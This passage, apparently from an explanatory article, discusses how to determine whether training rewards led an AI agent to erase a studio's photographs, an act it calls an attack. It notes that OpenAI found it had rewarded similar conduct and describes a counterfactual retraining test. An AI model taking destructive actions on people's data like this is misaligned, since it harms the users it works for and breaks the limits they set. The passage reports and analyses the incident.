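The developer's training records could narrow this down. OpenAI only discovered that it had rewarded conduct like the attack when it reviewed its own records, and outsiders couldn't have discovered this from the agents' logs. But finding a reward for similar behaviour doesn't prove that the reward caused this act. To test that, the developer would have to train another model without the reward and see whether it still erased the photographs. The studio can't run that experiment, though it can try a clearer instruction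 in an afternoon.
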